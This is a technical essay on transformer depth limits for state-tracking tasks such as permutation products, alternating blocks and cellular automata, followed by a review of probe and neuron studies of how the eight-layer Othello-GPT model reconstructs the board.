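Liu and colleagues' logarithmic construction uses different weights for each input length and omits the transformer's standard residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Merrill and Sabharwal remove both restrictions by looping one block of layers. If the weights may differ from layer to layer, their construction needs $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers for an input of length $n$, so 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols. (The paper's introduction gives 107 because it doesn't round up the logarithm.)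 With eight layers, the guarantee covers only a single symbol, so we can learn almost nothing from it about small networks.

### Where trained networks fail

Training can find shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols, and reached over 99% accuracy on every automaton, including $A_5$ and $S_5$. These are the best results from 20 runs, and training was often unstable. Automata in which order matters generally needed more layers.

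To find the point of failure, he and colleagues trained transformers with two, four and eight layers on lists of 8 to 256 permutations from $A_5$. Each network had states of 512 numbers and had to answer in a single pass. During training, they supplied the correct running product at every position so that a weak training signal couldn't explain a failure. They also recorded the tracked prefix, the last position up to which a network's running product is right at least 90% of the time.

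| Layers | Accuracy on the full product | Tracked prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | collapses at length 16 | about 8 |
| 4 | collapses at length 64 | about 30 |
| 8 | still 0.886 at length 64 | about 110 |

With two and four layers, the tracked prefix levels off and stays the same however much longer the list gets. The network fails because it can carry out only a certain number of steps, not because long inputs themselves disrupt it.

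If each layer combined updates only in pairs, the three networks could track 4, 16 and 256 permutations. The two smaller networks track more than this, so their layers must sometimes combine more than two updates at once. The largest tracks fewer than 256. Three depths are too few to show how the limit changes with depth.

He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to write down each running product before the next, and the networks answered correctly at every length up to 128. When the written products were replaced with filler, random symbols or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 0.0167 expected from guessing.

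Merrill and Sabharwal measured the effects of depth and width separately, using 100 million lists of up to 1,024 permutations from $A_5$. They varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers with a width of 512, and the width from 128 to 1,024 with six layers. For each setting they took the best run and noted $n$, the last position with at least 95% accuracy. With $d$ for the number of layers and $w$ for the width, the fitted lines are

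$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7,$$

with $r^2$ values of 0.93 and 0.98. Doubling the length that a network can handle takes about five more layers. Doubling the width adds only about seven permutations. On these lines, six layers reach about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 313, and a six-layer network would need a width of around $2^{49}$ to match that. Four widths can't support such an extrapolation, but they do show how little width buys here.

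Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the measured slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in their proof. The constant terms differ, however, since trained networks need far fewer layers for short lists than the formula gives. The four-layer networks trained by He and colleagues, which have the same width of 512, also track more permutations than the six-layer networks in this experiment. The exact limit therefore depends on the training as well as on the number of layers.

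### Alternating blocks of symbols

A much simpler task gives a more exact prediction without relying on an unproven conjecture. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) studies strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbba, which has three blocks. A network reads a string of $m$ blocks and must predict at each position which symbols may come next. This amounts to detecting whether the last block has begun.

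The theorem covers transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision, except inside the attention sums, and that have no positional encodings, which usually mark each symbol's position. A single layer can only compare how many a's and b's have occurred so far, so its output depends on their order only through the latest symbol. A second layer can count only the b's that have an a somewhere before them, a third can count the a's that follow such a b, and so on. Yang and colleagues prove that $k$ layers can solve the prediction task for $k+2$ blocks at every length, and that no choice of weights lets them do so for $k+3$.

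They trained networks with one to ten layers on strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 400. A string counted as correct only if the network got every position right. The table compares results at the predicted depth with results at one layer fewer.

| Blocks | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted number of layers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
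| Accuracy with one layer fewer (%) | 22 | 51 | 37 | 49 | 75 | 66 | 77 | 31 | 27 |
| Accuracy with the predicted number (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 62 |

The experiment covered 100 combinations of depth and number of blocks, with three to twelve blocks. The theory predicts success in 55 of them, and the networks scored at least 95% in 52 of those. In the 45 combinations where it predicts failure, no network scored above 77%. That is unusually good agreement between a theorem about what networks can express and an experiment on what they learn. The one clear miss, ten layers on twelve blocks, looks like a training problem, because the theorem implies that suitable weights exist.

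A network that is one layer short can still get three out of four strings right, because the theorem only rules out perfect accuracy across all lengths. It doesn't rule out a decent score on strings of a few hundred symbols. Yang and colleagues also left out positional encodings because they expected that, with them, the limit would appear only on extremely long inputs. They prove a similar hierarchy for several common encodings, using different strings, but they didn't test it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary transformers on short inputs than the table suggests.

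### Predicting a cellular automaton several steps ahead

A cellular automaton repeatedly applies one local rule to every cell in a row. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) uses rows of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of two neighbours on each side. These five cells have 32 possible arrangements, so there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. The network receives ten successive rows generated by a rule that never occurred in training. It has to infer the rule and predict later rows without being given the ones in between.

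Predicting one step ahead took two layers, two steps took at least four, three took seven, and four took ten. Inferring the rule wasn't the main obstacle, because when Burtsev gave a four-layer network the rule as part of the input, it predicted one and two steps almost perfectly but still got only about 75% of the cells right at three and four steps.

Each step of the cellular automaton takes two or three layers here, with no sign of the saving that comes from combining updates in pairs. This is probably because the combined updates grow too large. The product of two permutations is a single permutation, which takes no more room to store than either of them. But two steps of the automaton amount to one step of a rule that looks four cells to each side, and its table has $2^9 = 512$ entries instead of 32. For four steps, the table has $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ entries.

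*Beyond Memorization* (2025) repeats the task with a stricter measure that counts a prediction as correct only if all 20 cells are right. A four-layer transformer scored 0.95 at one step, 0.40 at two, and below 0.25 at three and four. One- and two-step predictions stopped improving beyond four to six layers, while three-step predictions kept improving up to about 12. Four-step predictions stayed poor even with 16 layers. Widening the network made little difference at any number of steps.

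The two studies count success differently, which may help explain why Burtsev found ten layers enough for four steps despite the failure at 16 layers. A network that got each cell right 95% of the time would get a whole row right only about 36% of the time if its errors were independent. Burtsev's networks were also trained to predict the intermediate rows. In *Beyond Memorization*, a four-layer network that learned to write out the intermediate rows scored above 90% at all four distances, so four layers were enough for each step.

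The TC0 bound can't explain these failures, because four steps is a fixed number and some constant-depth circuit can always carry out a fixed number of steps. The experiments measure how many steps a transformer with a given number of layers learns to carry out.

### Recognising a depth limit

A depth limit shows up in the results as high accuracy up to a certain number of dependent steps, followed by a sharp drop. Adding layers raises that number much more than adding width does. Having the model write out its intermediate results removes the limit without adding layers.

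The shift with added layers matters most, because training can fail for other reasons and produce a similar drop. He and colleagues included the group $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, which is solvable, though it also has 60 elements and order also matters in it. Two rounds of counting are enough for it, as for the walker. At length 128, four-layer networks still got only a quarter of the products right. They almost always narrowed the answer to the correct set of four candidates but chose among them at chance, so they had learned the first round of counting but not the second.

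Lack of depth also can't explain another of their results, in which a four-layer network trained to write down only every second running product did no better than guessing. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a chain of written steps has to grow with the input, but a chain half as long as the input also grows with it. Each step in that chain involves only two new permutations, and four layers can handle about 30 in one pass. Networks trained on the final answer alone, without the running products, failed even at adding eight numbers modulo 60.

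Gaps in the training data are another likely cause of errors. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, using strings in which about half the symbols were 1s. Accuracy fell on strings of the same length when the share of 1s moved away from a half. The network probably counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd, which goes wrong for counts that were rare in training. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, made no such errors. More layers wouldn't supply the missing counts, but more varied training data might.

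To test for a depth limit, an experimenter has to vary the number of dependent steps while keeping the inputs equally familiar, and repeat the test at several layer depths. In Othello, this would mean varying the length of a sequence of captures in which each capture depends on a colour that the previous one set.

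## Rebuilding the board from the list of moves

In Othello, a sequence of captures can each depend on the one before. The official starting position has white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on E4 and D5. If Black plays D3, White plays C3 and Black plays C4, each move changes the colour of the disc on D4.

| Move | Player | Capturing line | D4 before | D4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Black | D3, D4, D5 (column) | white | black |
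| C3 | White | C3, D4, E5 (diagonal) | black | white |
| C4 | Black | C4, D4, E4 (row) | white | black |

No other disc flips, because every other line from these squares either starts with one of the mover's own discs or reaches an empty square. Each capture depends on the one before it. If D3 hadn't turned D4 black, C3 would capture nothing and be illegal. If C3 hadn't turned D4 white again, C4 would be illegal too.

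The flips form a chain in which each can depend on earlier ones. No such chain arises when the board is known, because the colours already on it determine all of a move's captures.

The order of the moves matters as well. The openings D3, C3, F5, E3 and D3, E3, F5, C3 differ only in the order of White's two moves. In the first, White's C3 captures D4, which lies between C3 and the white disc on E5. In the second, Black's F5 turns E5 black before White plays C3, so D4 stays black. Black can then play C4 after the first opening but not after the second. A network that tracked only which player had moved on each square would get one of these positions wrong.

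If the list also recorded which discs each move flipped, the colours would be easy to find. A disc that has flipped an odd number of times is the opposite of its starting colour, so the network could count each disc's flips and check whether the count is odd. Finding the flips is the difficult part, and forfeited turns, or passes, make it harder. In the formal definition by Chawla and colleagues, a pass is a move like any other, but Othello-GPT's lists leave passes out. Whether a player had to pass depends on the whole board at that moment, and a pass changes who makes every later move.

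### One move per layer

The most direct method is to apply the update rule once per layer. Given the right weights, one layer can apply one move exactly. Its attention step copies the board from the previous position in the list, exchanging "mine" and "theirs". Its MLP step then uses 960 units, one for each board pattern in which a new disc captures others. A unit fires if the new disc is on its square and its pattern is present, and its output flips the captured discs.

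With layers numbered from 0, the board after move $t$ is ready after layer $t-1$. An eight-layer network could therefore compute the board as it stands after move 8, but checking legality exactly takes two more MLP steps. That leaves six layers for updates, so the network would have the right board in time to check legality only for the first six moves, while Othello-GPT has to handle up to 59.

In a footnote to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues argue against a move-by-move replay. They had found that the network's activations contain both the board and which discs have just flipped. Those flips are the difference between one board and the next, so a recurrent program could add them up as the game went on. A transformer that did this, they point out, would need 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game. People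 can follow a game by updating their picture of the board after every move, but an eight-layer network can make at most eight such updates in sequence.

The argument assumes that each layer applies one move, but a wide enough layer could apply two or three. Its units would then have to detect combinations of patterns, because the first move can change which lines the second one captures. Even at three moves per layer, six layers would cover only 18 moves. The argument is therefore convincing that the network doesn't replay the full game, but it doesn't show what the network does instead.

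### Finished boards arrive too late

Counting layers understates the problem, because each layer can read only what the same layer received at earlier positions. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *information flow in transformers* that the network can therefore read heavily processed results only when it has few layers left to use them.

Suppose layer 5 finishes computing the board at every position, whether ten moves have been played or fifty. The board after move 50 is only one update away from the board after move 49, so the finished board at move 49 would be the ideal starting point for move 50. But layer 6 is the first layer that can read that board, which is too late to help because layer 5 has already computed the board after move 50.

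This rules out the design a programmer would probably try first, in which a single component in one layer decides which discs each move flips. To decide what move 50 flips, the component needs the colours after move 49, which depend on its own earlier decisions. But a layer can't take its own outputs from earlier positions as inputs.

Recurrent networks can pass their finished state to the next position. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) trained several kinds of network to multiply permutations. A one-layer recurrent network learned the task at every length they tested, while transformers needed more layers for longer lists. So the task isn't hard for a network that can pass its state forward.

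Anything that a transformer uses from earlier positions to build the current board must therefore be only partly computed. A partial result can still be exact, so this does not imply that the network relies on heuristics. The result might cover only a short stretch of the game, or only the squares whose colour is already certain. A network might also finish the top half of the board before the bottom half, although this seems like a poor strategy because captures cross between the halves and play may stay in one half for a while.

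### Refining a rough board

One way out is to start with a rough board at every position and improve all of them together. Let $\hat B_t^{\,l}$ be the estimate of the board after move $t$ on its way into layer $l$. Each layer applies the latest move to the previous position's estimate:

$$\hat B_t^{\,l+1} = U(m_t,\ \hat B_{t-1}^{\,l}).$$

The starting board is always known, so $k$ layers give the exact board after each of the first $k$ moves. At later positions, they amount to replaying the last $k$ moves from a rough board. The method therefore guarantees an exact board for no more moves than direct replay does, but it also gives the network an approximate board at every later position.

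How well this works depends on what the rough board gets wrong. Suppose it shows every disc in the colour it had when it first appeared. For the opening D3, E3, F5, C3, the estimate of the board after the fourth move develops like this:

| After layer | Moves replayed | Squares still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C3 | D4, E5 |
| 1 | F5, C3 | D4 |
| 2 | E3, F5, C3 | D4 |
| 3 | all four | none |

D4 stays wrong the longest because it flipped on the first move and hasn't flipped since. In a long game, any disc that last flipped before the replayed stretch can be wrong in the same way. Errors can also spread, because a disc with the wrong colour can make the replay include a capture that never happened or miss one that did.

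A better version would collect flips from all earlier positions instead of copying only the previous board. At each position, the model first estimates what that move flipped. At every later position, it then counts the flips, corrects the colours, and estimates that position's captures again. In this example, the second round of estimates already contains every flip. Each round probably takes two layers, one to turn the counts into colours and one to find captures, so there is no gain over four moves. Over forty moves the gain could be large, because old flips no longer drop out of the calculation. Captures in separate parts of the board can also be computed at the same time, so the number of rounds is set by how far one capture's result depends on another's, which can be much less than the number of moves.

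Refinement also explains one kind of redundancy. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so every layer that looks for captures needs its own detectors. A researcher examining such a network would find several copies of the same local test, even if every copy were exact. The copies exist because the layers don't share weights, not because there are too few layers. A 60-layer network that replayed the game move by move would contain even more copies, while a loop that reused the same weights would need only one.

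### Combining moves in pairs

The network could instead combine neighbouring moves, then neighbouring pairs, and so on, as in the logarithmic method for permutations. Six levels cover $2^6 = 64$ moves, enough for a whole game. If each level took one layer, eight layers would be exactly enough, with layers 0 to 5 finishing the board and layers 6 and 7 checking legality.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that the intermediate results of this method are maps from an initial state to a final one, rather than states. These maps would be difficult for each layer of an Othello network to store. To combine moves 21 to 24 before the board after move 20 is available, the network would have to represent what those four moves do to any board that might come before them.

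Such a map is compact for permutations but far larger for Othello. The occupied squares can be read from the move list, but 30 discs can still have $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, combinations of colours, and a table would need an entry for each. The general construction for finite automata is even larger, because the width of its MLP is proportional to the square of the number of possible boards. Each of the 60 playable squares has three possible contents and each of the four centre squares has two, so there are up to $3^{60} \times 2^4$, or about $7 \times 10^{29}$, boards.

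Real captures have much more structure than an arbitrary table. A single move describes its effect on a board very briefly, and a list of four moves briefly describes their combined effect. But a list saves no time, because the network still has to apply the moves one after another. To save time, it needs a summary of many moves that a single layer can apply at once, and there is no obvious way to keep such a summary small. Many arrangements of the board can never occur, which may help, though it is hard to say by how much.

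*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) makes a similar distinction for state tracking in general. Depth limits a transformer when each state depends on the one before it, but much less when several updates can be combined into one simpler function. The paper cites a proof by Fagnou and colleagues that an entity-tracking task with $n$ changes takes $\log n + 1$ layers, or about seven layers for 60 changes if the logarithm is base 2. Othello would have the same advantage only if its updates could be combined as simply.

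If a trained network uses pairwise combination, the share of positions at which a probe can read the correct state should double with each layer, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. In Othello, the complete board would be available up to move 2 after layer 0, up to move 32 after layer 4, and for the whole game after layer 5. If the network uses refinement instead, a probe would find rough boards at all positions from the start, and they would improve gradually with each layer.

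### Inferring flips from legal moves

Both methods work for any list of moves that obeys the update rule, but Othello-GPT's input contains only legal moves, which provides more information. A legal move captures at least one disc, so if only one line from the new disc could contain a capture, that line must contain one, whatever the colours seem to be.

To contain a capture, a line needs at least two occupied squares in a row next to the new disc, one for the captured disc and one for the disc that closes the line. In the opening D3, C3, C4, each move has exactly one such line:

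- D3 has D4 and D5 below it.
- C3 has D4 and E5 on the diagonal.
- C4 has D4 and E4 to its right.

Each line holds exactly two discs, so the nearer one must have flipped. That disc is D4 in all three cases. The network can compute this at all three positions simultaneously from the occupied squares alone, then count three flips of D4. It therefore doesn't need to compute the three steps of the opening in order.

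This shortcut is exact whenever it applies. If the only possible line holds three or more discs, the move's legality still implies that the nearest one flipped, but not how far the capture went. Occupied squares are easy to find. A square stays occupied once a player has used it, so the network only has to check whether the square appears earlier in the list.

It stops working when a move has several possible lines of capture. In both four-move openings above, Black's F5 could capture along the row, where E5 and D5 are occupied, or along the diagonal, where E4 and D3 are. After D3 and C3, it captures only E5. After D3 and E3, it captures both E5 and E4. The same squares on these lines are occupied and the move is legal in both cases, so only the colours of the discs determine which are captured. As the board fills up, more lines become possible and a move's legality provides less information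 about each line. A count over random games would show how many moves still have only one possible line.

Legality can also help the other methods. Each flip it settles gives refinement a known starting point and removes one link from a chain of dependent flips. A newly placed disc is another known point, since it has the mover's colour until the opponent captures it. A corner disc keeps its colour for the rest of the game, because no line has squares on both sides of a corner. The network then needs only enough serial steps to cover the stretches between these known points.

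A network that relies on moves being legal doesn't have the full update rule, however. Given a move that captures nothing, a program that applied only the update rule would place the disc and flip nothing, but this network might record a flip that never happened. It could make that mistake and still be right about every game in its training data. Whether to call its method a heuristic is partly a matter of definition, because the method is always right about legal games but doesn't match the rule for every possible board and move.

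### A finite game and the theory of growing inputs

A whole game, like a single board, has a fixed maximum size. The input contains at most 59 moves, and each can be specified in six bits, so 354 bits are enough for any game. By the lemma, a circuit of depth 3 can compute any yes-or-no function, so one with about $2^{354}$, or $4 \times 10^{106}$, gates could give the colour of any square. No theorem about constant depth rules out an eight-layer transformer that reconstructs every board exactly.

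At the other extreme, a network with 61 layers could replay all 59 moves and check legality with 960 units per MLP step. The practical question is how wide an eight-layer network has to be. Neither construction gives a useful estimate, because the replay needs too many layers and the lookup circuit needs far too many gates. An answer would have to come from the structure of Othello captures.

Chess is the closest board game with a hardness proof. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal define chess state tracking as a problem whose input is a chessboard and a list of moves, each given as the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. The output is the final board, or a special "null" result if any move was illegal. They prove that the problem is NC1-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NC1. So, as with permutations, no fixed-depth transformer that meets the conditions of the TC0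 bound can solve it for lists of every length, unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class.

The proof turns permutations of five objects into chess moves. A black rook stands on A8, with four black queens on B8 to E8. To exchange the first and third pieces, Black makes six moves through the empty squares in front of them, while White uses up its turns by moving a piece back and forth between A1 and B1. These twelve moves exchange whatever stands on A8 and C8, since rooks and queens can both move in straight lines. Any permutation is a series of such exchanges, so a program that can determine whether the rook is back on A8 can also determine whether the first object is back in its place.

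A move written only as two squares doesn't show which piece moved, so the program has to track where each piece is. The proof covers this notation, and the paper notes that standard chess notation, which includes the type of piece, may make tracking easier. Othello's move lists similarly omit the flips. If they included the flips, a constant-depth circuit with majority gates could find each disc's colour by counting them, for lists of any length.

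The chess result doesn't apply to ordinary Othello. Chess pieces can return to their old squares, so if we ignore draws by repetition, as the proof does, a game on a board of fixed size can be as long as we like. Each Othello move permanently fills a square, so a game has at most 60 moves. To ask the same question about Othello, we have to let the board grow to $n$ by $n$ squares.

On such a board, a program can find the final position quickly by making the moves in order. There are at most $n^2 - 4$ moves, and each requires checking eight lines. The harder question is whether the same work can fit into a fixed number of parallel steps. The chess proof doesn't settle this, because discs in Othello never move and every step of a construction would have to use fresh squares. Deciding who wins from a given position is a separate problem that involves comparing many possible futures, so a proof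 that choosing the best move is hard would not show that working out the board from past moves is hard.

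## How the eight-layer model keeps track of the board

Researchers have examined Othello-GPT's internals to learn how its eight layers reconstruct the board, because no theorem establishes how they must do it. They usually describe the network as first updating an internal board and then using that board to predict legal moves, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) does. Most of what we know about the first step comes from linear probes and from a few neurons that researchers have traced by hand.

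### How much of the board each layer has

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an eight-layer model on games of random legal moves, then fitted a separate linear probe to each layer's output. Each probe labels each of the 64 squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty". Accuracy is 90.8% after layer 0, rises with every layer up to layer 5, and then stays at 99.5%. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, found a similar rise in another eight-layer model.

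These figures are less impressive than they look, because much of the board is easy to track. The network can read the occupied squares directly from the move list. According to the research note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, attention heads in layer 0 pass this information from the position where the square was played to later positions. In *othello gpt 0* (2025), a replication on a six-by-six board, a probe could identify empty squares perfectly after the first attention step, before the first MLP step. The colours are harder, and overall accuracy did not peak until layers 4 and 5, at just over 98%.

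Even the colours are partly predictable without working out any captures, since many discs still have the colour they started with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far this goes. Garg trained ordinary classifiers to predict the contents of a square from a summary of the move list, with no access to the network's activations. There were three versions of the summary, each adding to the one before:

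| Information in the summary | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The move number and the square's place on the board | 62% |
| Also whether one of the last four moves used the square, who made it, and how far the square is from the latest move | 66% |
| Also whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did, and how many moves ago | 81% |

Always choosing the most common label would score 46%. The third summary is equivalent to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, so its accuracy is the baseline for ignoring flips. On occupied squares alone, its accuracy is only 65%.

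Hazineh and colleagues use linear probes, so the fairest comparison is with a linear classifier. Given the third summary, this classifier scores 80.3%. Only the effects of flips can account for the remaining 19.7 percentage points, called the headroom. A probe with accuracy $a$, in percent, recovers a share $(a - 80.3)/19.7$ of the headroom.

| After layer | Squares right (%) | Wrong squares per board | Headroom recovered (%) |
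|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 5.9 | 53 |
| 1 | 94.8 | 3.3 | 74 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 1.9 | 85 |
| 3 | 98.3 | 1.1 | 91 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 0.6 | 95 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 99.5 | 0.3 | 97 |

The last column is only approximate because it combines two studies with different probes. Hazineh and colleagues probed a model they had trained themselves, while Garg used the released Othello-GPT and a different set of games. Garg's linear probe reached 98.6% at its best layer, which is 93% of the headroom instead of 97%. It had only about 4,700 training positions per square, and Garg treats its accuracy as a lower bound. The column's general pattern should hold despite these differences, but the gap between 95% and 97% is not reliable.

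The floor also explains the early trouble with "black" and "white" labels. Garg's linear probe for those labels scores 74.5%, slightly less than the 76.2% that a linear classifier gets from the disc placements alone. Adding the network's activations to the placements didn't improve the "black" and "white" predictions, but it improved the "mine" and "theirs" predictions by 18 percentage points. A linear probe therefore recovers the effects of flips only when the labels depend on whose turn it is.

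### What the rise in accuracy rules out

The most surprising result in the table is that layer 0 recovers about half of the headroom, even though it comes too early to work through a chain of dependent flips. Much of the effect of flips must therefore be predictable from tests on the move list that don't depend on earlier results. Garg points out that a floor that approximated flips heuristically would be higher. Layer 0 may be using a similar approximation, so recovering headroom doesn't show that a layer applies the capture rule.

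Each of the next five layers removes between 41% and 47% of the errors the previous layer left. This is about what we would expect if the network repeatedly refined a rough estimate of the board.

Pairwise combination would finish the board only up to move 2 after layer 0 and up to move 32 after layer 4. If a probe found only disc placements at later positions, it could recover at most about 3% of the headroom after layer 0 and 54% after layer 4. The measured shares are much higher, at 53% and 95%. The network may still combine some moves in pairs, but it can't be relying on that method alone.

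### Copying colours from earlier moves

Hazineh and colleagues found that most attention heads in their model attend only to one player's moves. They call these heads "mine" if they attend to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and "theirs" if they attend to the opponent's. Together, these heads make up at least 87% of the heads in layers 2 to 5, but only about a quarter of those in layers 6 and 7.

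*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) suggests that, for each square, these heads copy the colour the square had at earlier positions and add the copies together. Recent moves count for more because the heads attend less to distant ones. Positions where the square had just flipped also count for more, because a fresh flip leaves a strong signal in the activations. The total therefore tends to match the colour the square took on when it last flipped.

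A "mine" head copies board labels from the positions after the player's own moves. It was the opponent's turn at those positions, so the labels are from the opponent's side and the head has to swap "mine" and "theirs". A "theirs" head can copy the labels unchanged because it was the player's turn after each of the opponent's moves.

Maar's worked example follows one disc at position 19 of a game. The disc enters layer 1 with the label "theirs". It had flipped at position 16, and layer 0 had recorded that flip, but the estimate at position 18 did not reflect it. The attention step in layer 1 gives position 16 the most weight and changes the label to "mine", the correct colour before the latest move. The latest move captures the disc, so a single neuron in the MLP step then marks it as flipped and as "theirs". The label is the same before and after layer 1, but the layer has corrected the old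 board and applied the new move to it.

This is much like refining a rough board, except that attention draws on roughly the last ten moves instead of only the previous board. An error at one position therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the next if the network recorded the relevant flip at a nearby position.

To measure how much of the attention step this account explains, Maar took the activations from 64,000 games and kept only the "mine", "yours" and "flipped" directions and the average activation. He then compared the colours that probes read from the attention output with and without this simplification. On occupied squares, they agreed 81.8% of the time. Keeping only the "flipped" direction gave 76.8%, so that direction accounts for most of the agreement. For some combinations of layer, position and square, the agreement was as high as 97%.

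An agreement of 81.8% is decent but not very high, since guessing between two colours would agree about half the time. The figure measures how well the account matches the network's attention output, not the real board. Maar calls his account a rough approximation and thinks the network does something more complicated. He also forgot to include the direction for a newly placed disc, which may have lowered the score.

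### A weakness when a player passes

The heads distinguish the two players by counting back an even or an odd number of moves. Maar found that their attention patterns hardly change from game to game, with an average variance of 0.0007 over 200 games. Counting this way works as long as the players alternate. After a pass, the same player has made two moves in a row, which shifts the count by one for every move before the pass. Fixed patterns would then attribute those moves to the wrong players, unless another part of the network corrected for it.

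Garg found that the released model's top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall but only 98.67% of the time after a pass, so the error rate was about twenty times higher after a pass. The alternating heads are a likely cause, though nobody has shown this.

A method that assumes strict alternation is a heuristic because it works for most positions but fails in a predictable case.

### Each layer is accurate up to some move

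Maar also plotted probe accuracy on occupied squares for every layer and every position in the game. In each layer, accuracy is very high up to some move and then falls.

Refinement, direct replay and pairwise combination all predict this decline, since all three settle the early positions first, so the decline alone can't distinguish them. But neither replay nor pairwise combination explains how layer 0 already has nine out of ten squares right, averaged over whole games.

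The decline doesn't prove a shortage of serial steps either, because late positions are also harder for having more discs and more possible lines of capture. To test for a shortage, an experiment would have to compare positions at the same move number that differ in their longest chain of dependent flips.

Discs that can no longer flip would make useful fixed points for refinement. Du and colleagues looked for signs of such discs using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features. They found features that predicted "stable" discs mainly in layers 1 to 3. However, their definition counts an edge disc as stable if it is next to any stable disc, whatever the colours. A white disc on B1 next to a black disc on A1 would qualify, even though Black could capture it by playing C1. The results also varied between random seeds. The features may therefore represent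 corners and edges rather than stability.

### When the board is ready to use

Several findings suggest that the model's representation of the board is mostly complete by layer 5. Probe accuracy stops rising there, and the share of "mine" and "theirs" heads falls sharply afterwards. Cao and colleagues also chose to read the network after layer 5 because accuracy was high there.

Hazineh and colleagues tested when the network uses the board by editing the activations so that the probe decoded a different position. If the network uses the board, its predicted moves should change to match the new position. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predictions, even though the probes there were about as accurate as in any other layer. The network has presumably already used the board by then. They suspect that the network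 may depend more on surface statistics late in the game, but they didn't test this.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited every layer at once to recolour or remove a disc on the model's internal board. Across 1,000 test positions, the predicted moves then matched the altered board with almost no errors. They tried ten edit strengths for each position, which made success easier, but the result is still good evidence that the network uses its internal board to predict moves.

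They also found some structure in how the network stores the board. A standard probe has 192 separate directions, one for each square and label. Their probe builds these from a set of vectors for squares and another for colours, and still reaches 99%. The saving is modest, since telling three labels apart takes only two numbers per square, or 128 for the board, and their compressed version uses 104. More importantly, we can learn little from this storage format about how the network works out what is on each square.

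### The A4 rule

The best-documented step in filling in the colours is a rule about A4, a square on the edge of the board. Jennifer Lin and colleagues reported it in 2024, and the research note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* gives the details. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, neuron 421 in layer 1 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The labels are from the next player's point of view, so "theirs" is the colour of the player who has just moved.

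Cao and colleagues describe this as a neuron that fires after a capturing move and flips the opponent's discs. That description overstates how closely the neuron follows the real capture rule. The neuron responds only to which squares are occupied, not to whether B4 held an opponent's disc or whether a friendly disc closed the line.

This is close to the shortcut of inferring flips from the legality of a move. Any capture along this line needs discs on B4 and C4, and after the capture both have the colour of the player who just moved. So when no other line from A4 could contain a capture, the rule is exact for B4 and C4. It is still a guess for D4, because a capture can end at C4 whatever is on D4.

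It goes wrong when A4 captured along a different line. The note examines 50 games:

| Situation when A4 is played | Games | Neuron 421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | stays silent |
| B4 and C4 are both theirs | 37 | pushes them the right way |
| B4 or C4 is mine | 7 | pushes at least one the wrong way |

The neuron therefore fires in 44 games and is right about both squares in 37 of them, or 84%.

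The note traces part of the mechanism back to layer 0. One neuron there detects that the latest move was A4 and helps to activate neuron 421. Another neuron blocks it if B4 is empty. Three attention heads switch off the blocking neuron if B4 is among the earlier moves. The note doesn't trace how the network checks C4.

In the seven games where the neuron misfires, the network still settles on the right colours. It does so in layer 3 in four of the games, layer 4 in two, and layer 1 in one. In the note, a colour counts as settled once the probe gives it a probability above 80%. In two of these games, a square already looked like "theirs" after layer 0, so neuron 421 reinforced the mistake but didn't cause it. Because the probe directions are the same for every layer, some of the apparent confusion in early layers may come from a poor fit between the probe and the layer.

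Later layers have better information about the squares along the other lines, and attention can bring in corrected boards from earlier positions. Either could explain the corrections. The note reports the corrections but doesn't identify the components responsible.

The note estimates this rule's importance in one case, where the network changed its estimate of C4 between layers 0 and 1. Neuron 421 accounted for about 37% of the change, and the playing of A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the rule explains an estimated 20–25% of the change. Two more neurons in the same layer, which also push several squares on this line towards "theirs", contributed another 30%. We would expect such overlap from a distributed heuristic, but this evidence comes from a single square at a single move. The note conjectures that the network adds up many rules like this one, and leaves the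 broader claim for future work.

### A catalogue of flip detectors that failed

Maar tried to test a more orderly version of this idea on the whole board. Each rule in his catalogue specifies a disc that closes the line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip, from one to six. An exact update would use a detector for every such capture, and he had already seen neurons that seemed to fit.

For every rule and every neuron, he compared the neuron's average activation over 10,000 games when the rule held and when it didn't. If the difference exceeded 0.17, he counted the neuron as matching the rule. Most rules had few or no matching neurons, but some had many, especially in later layers.

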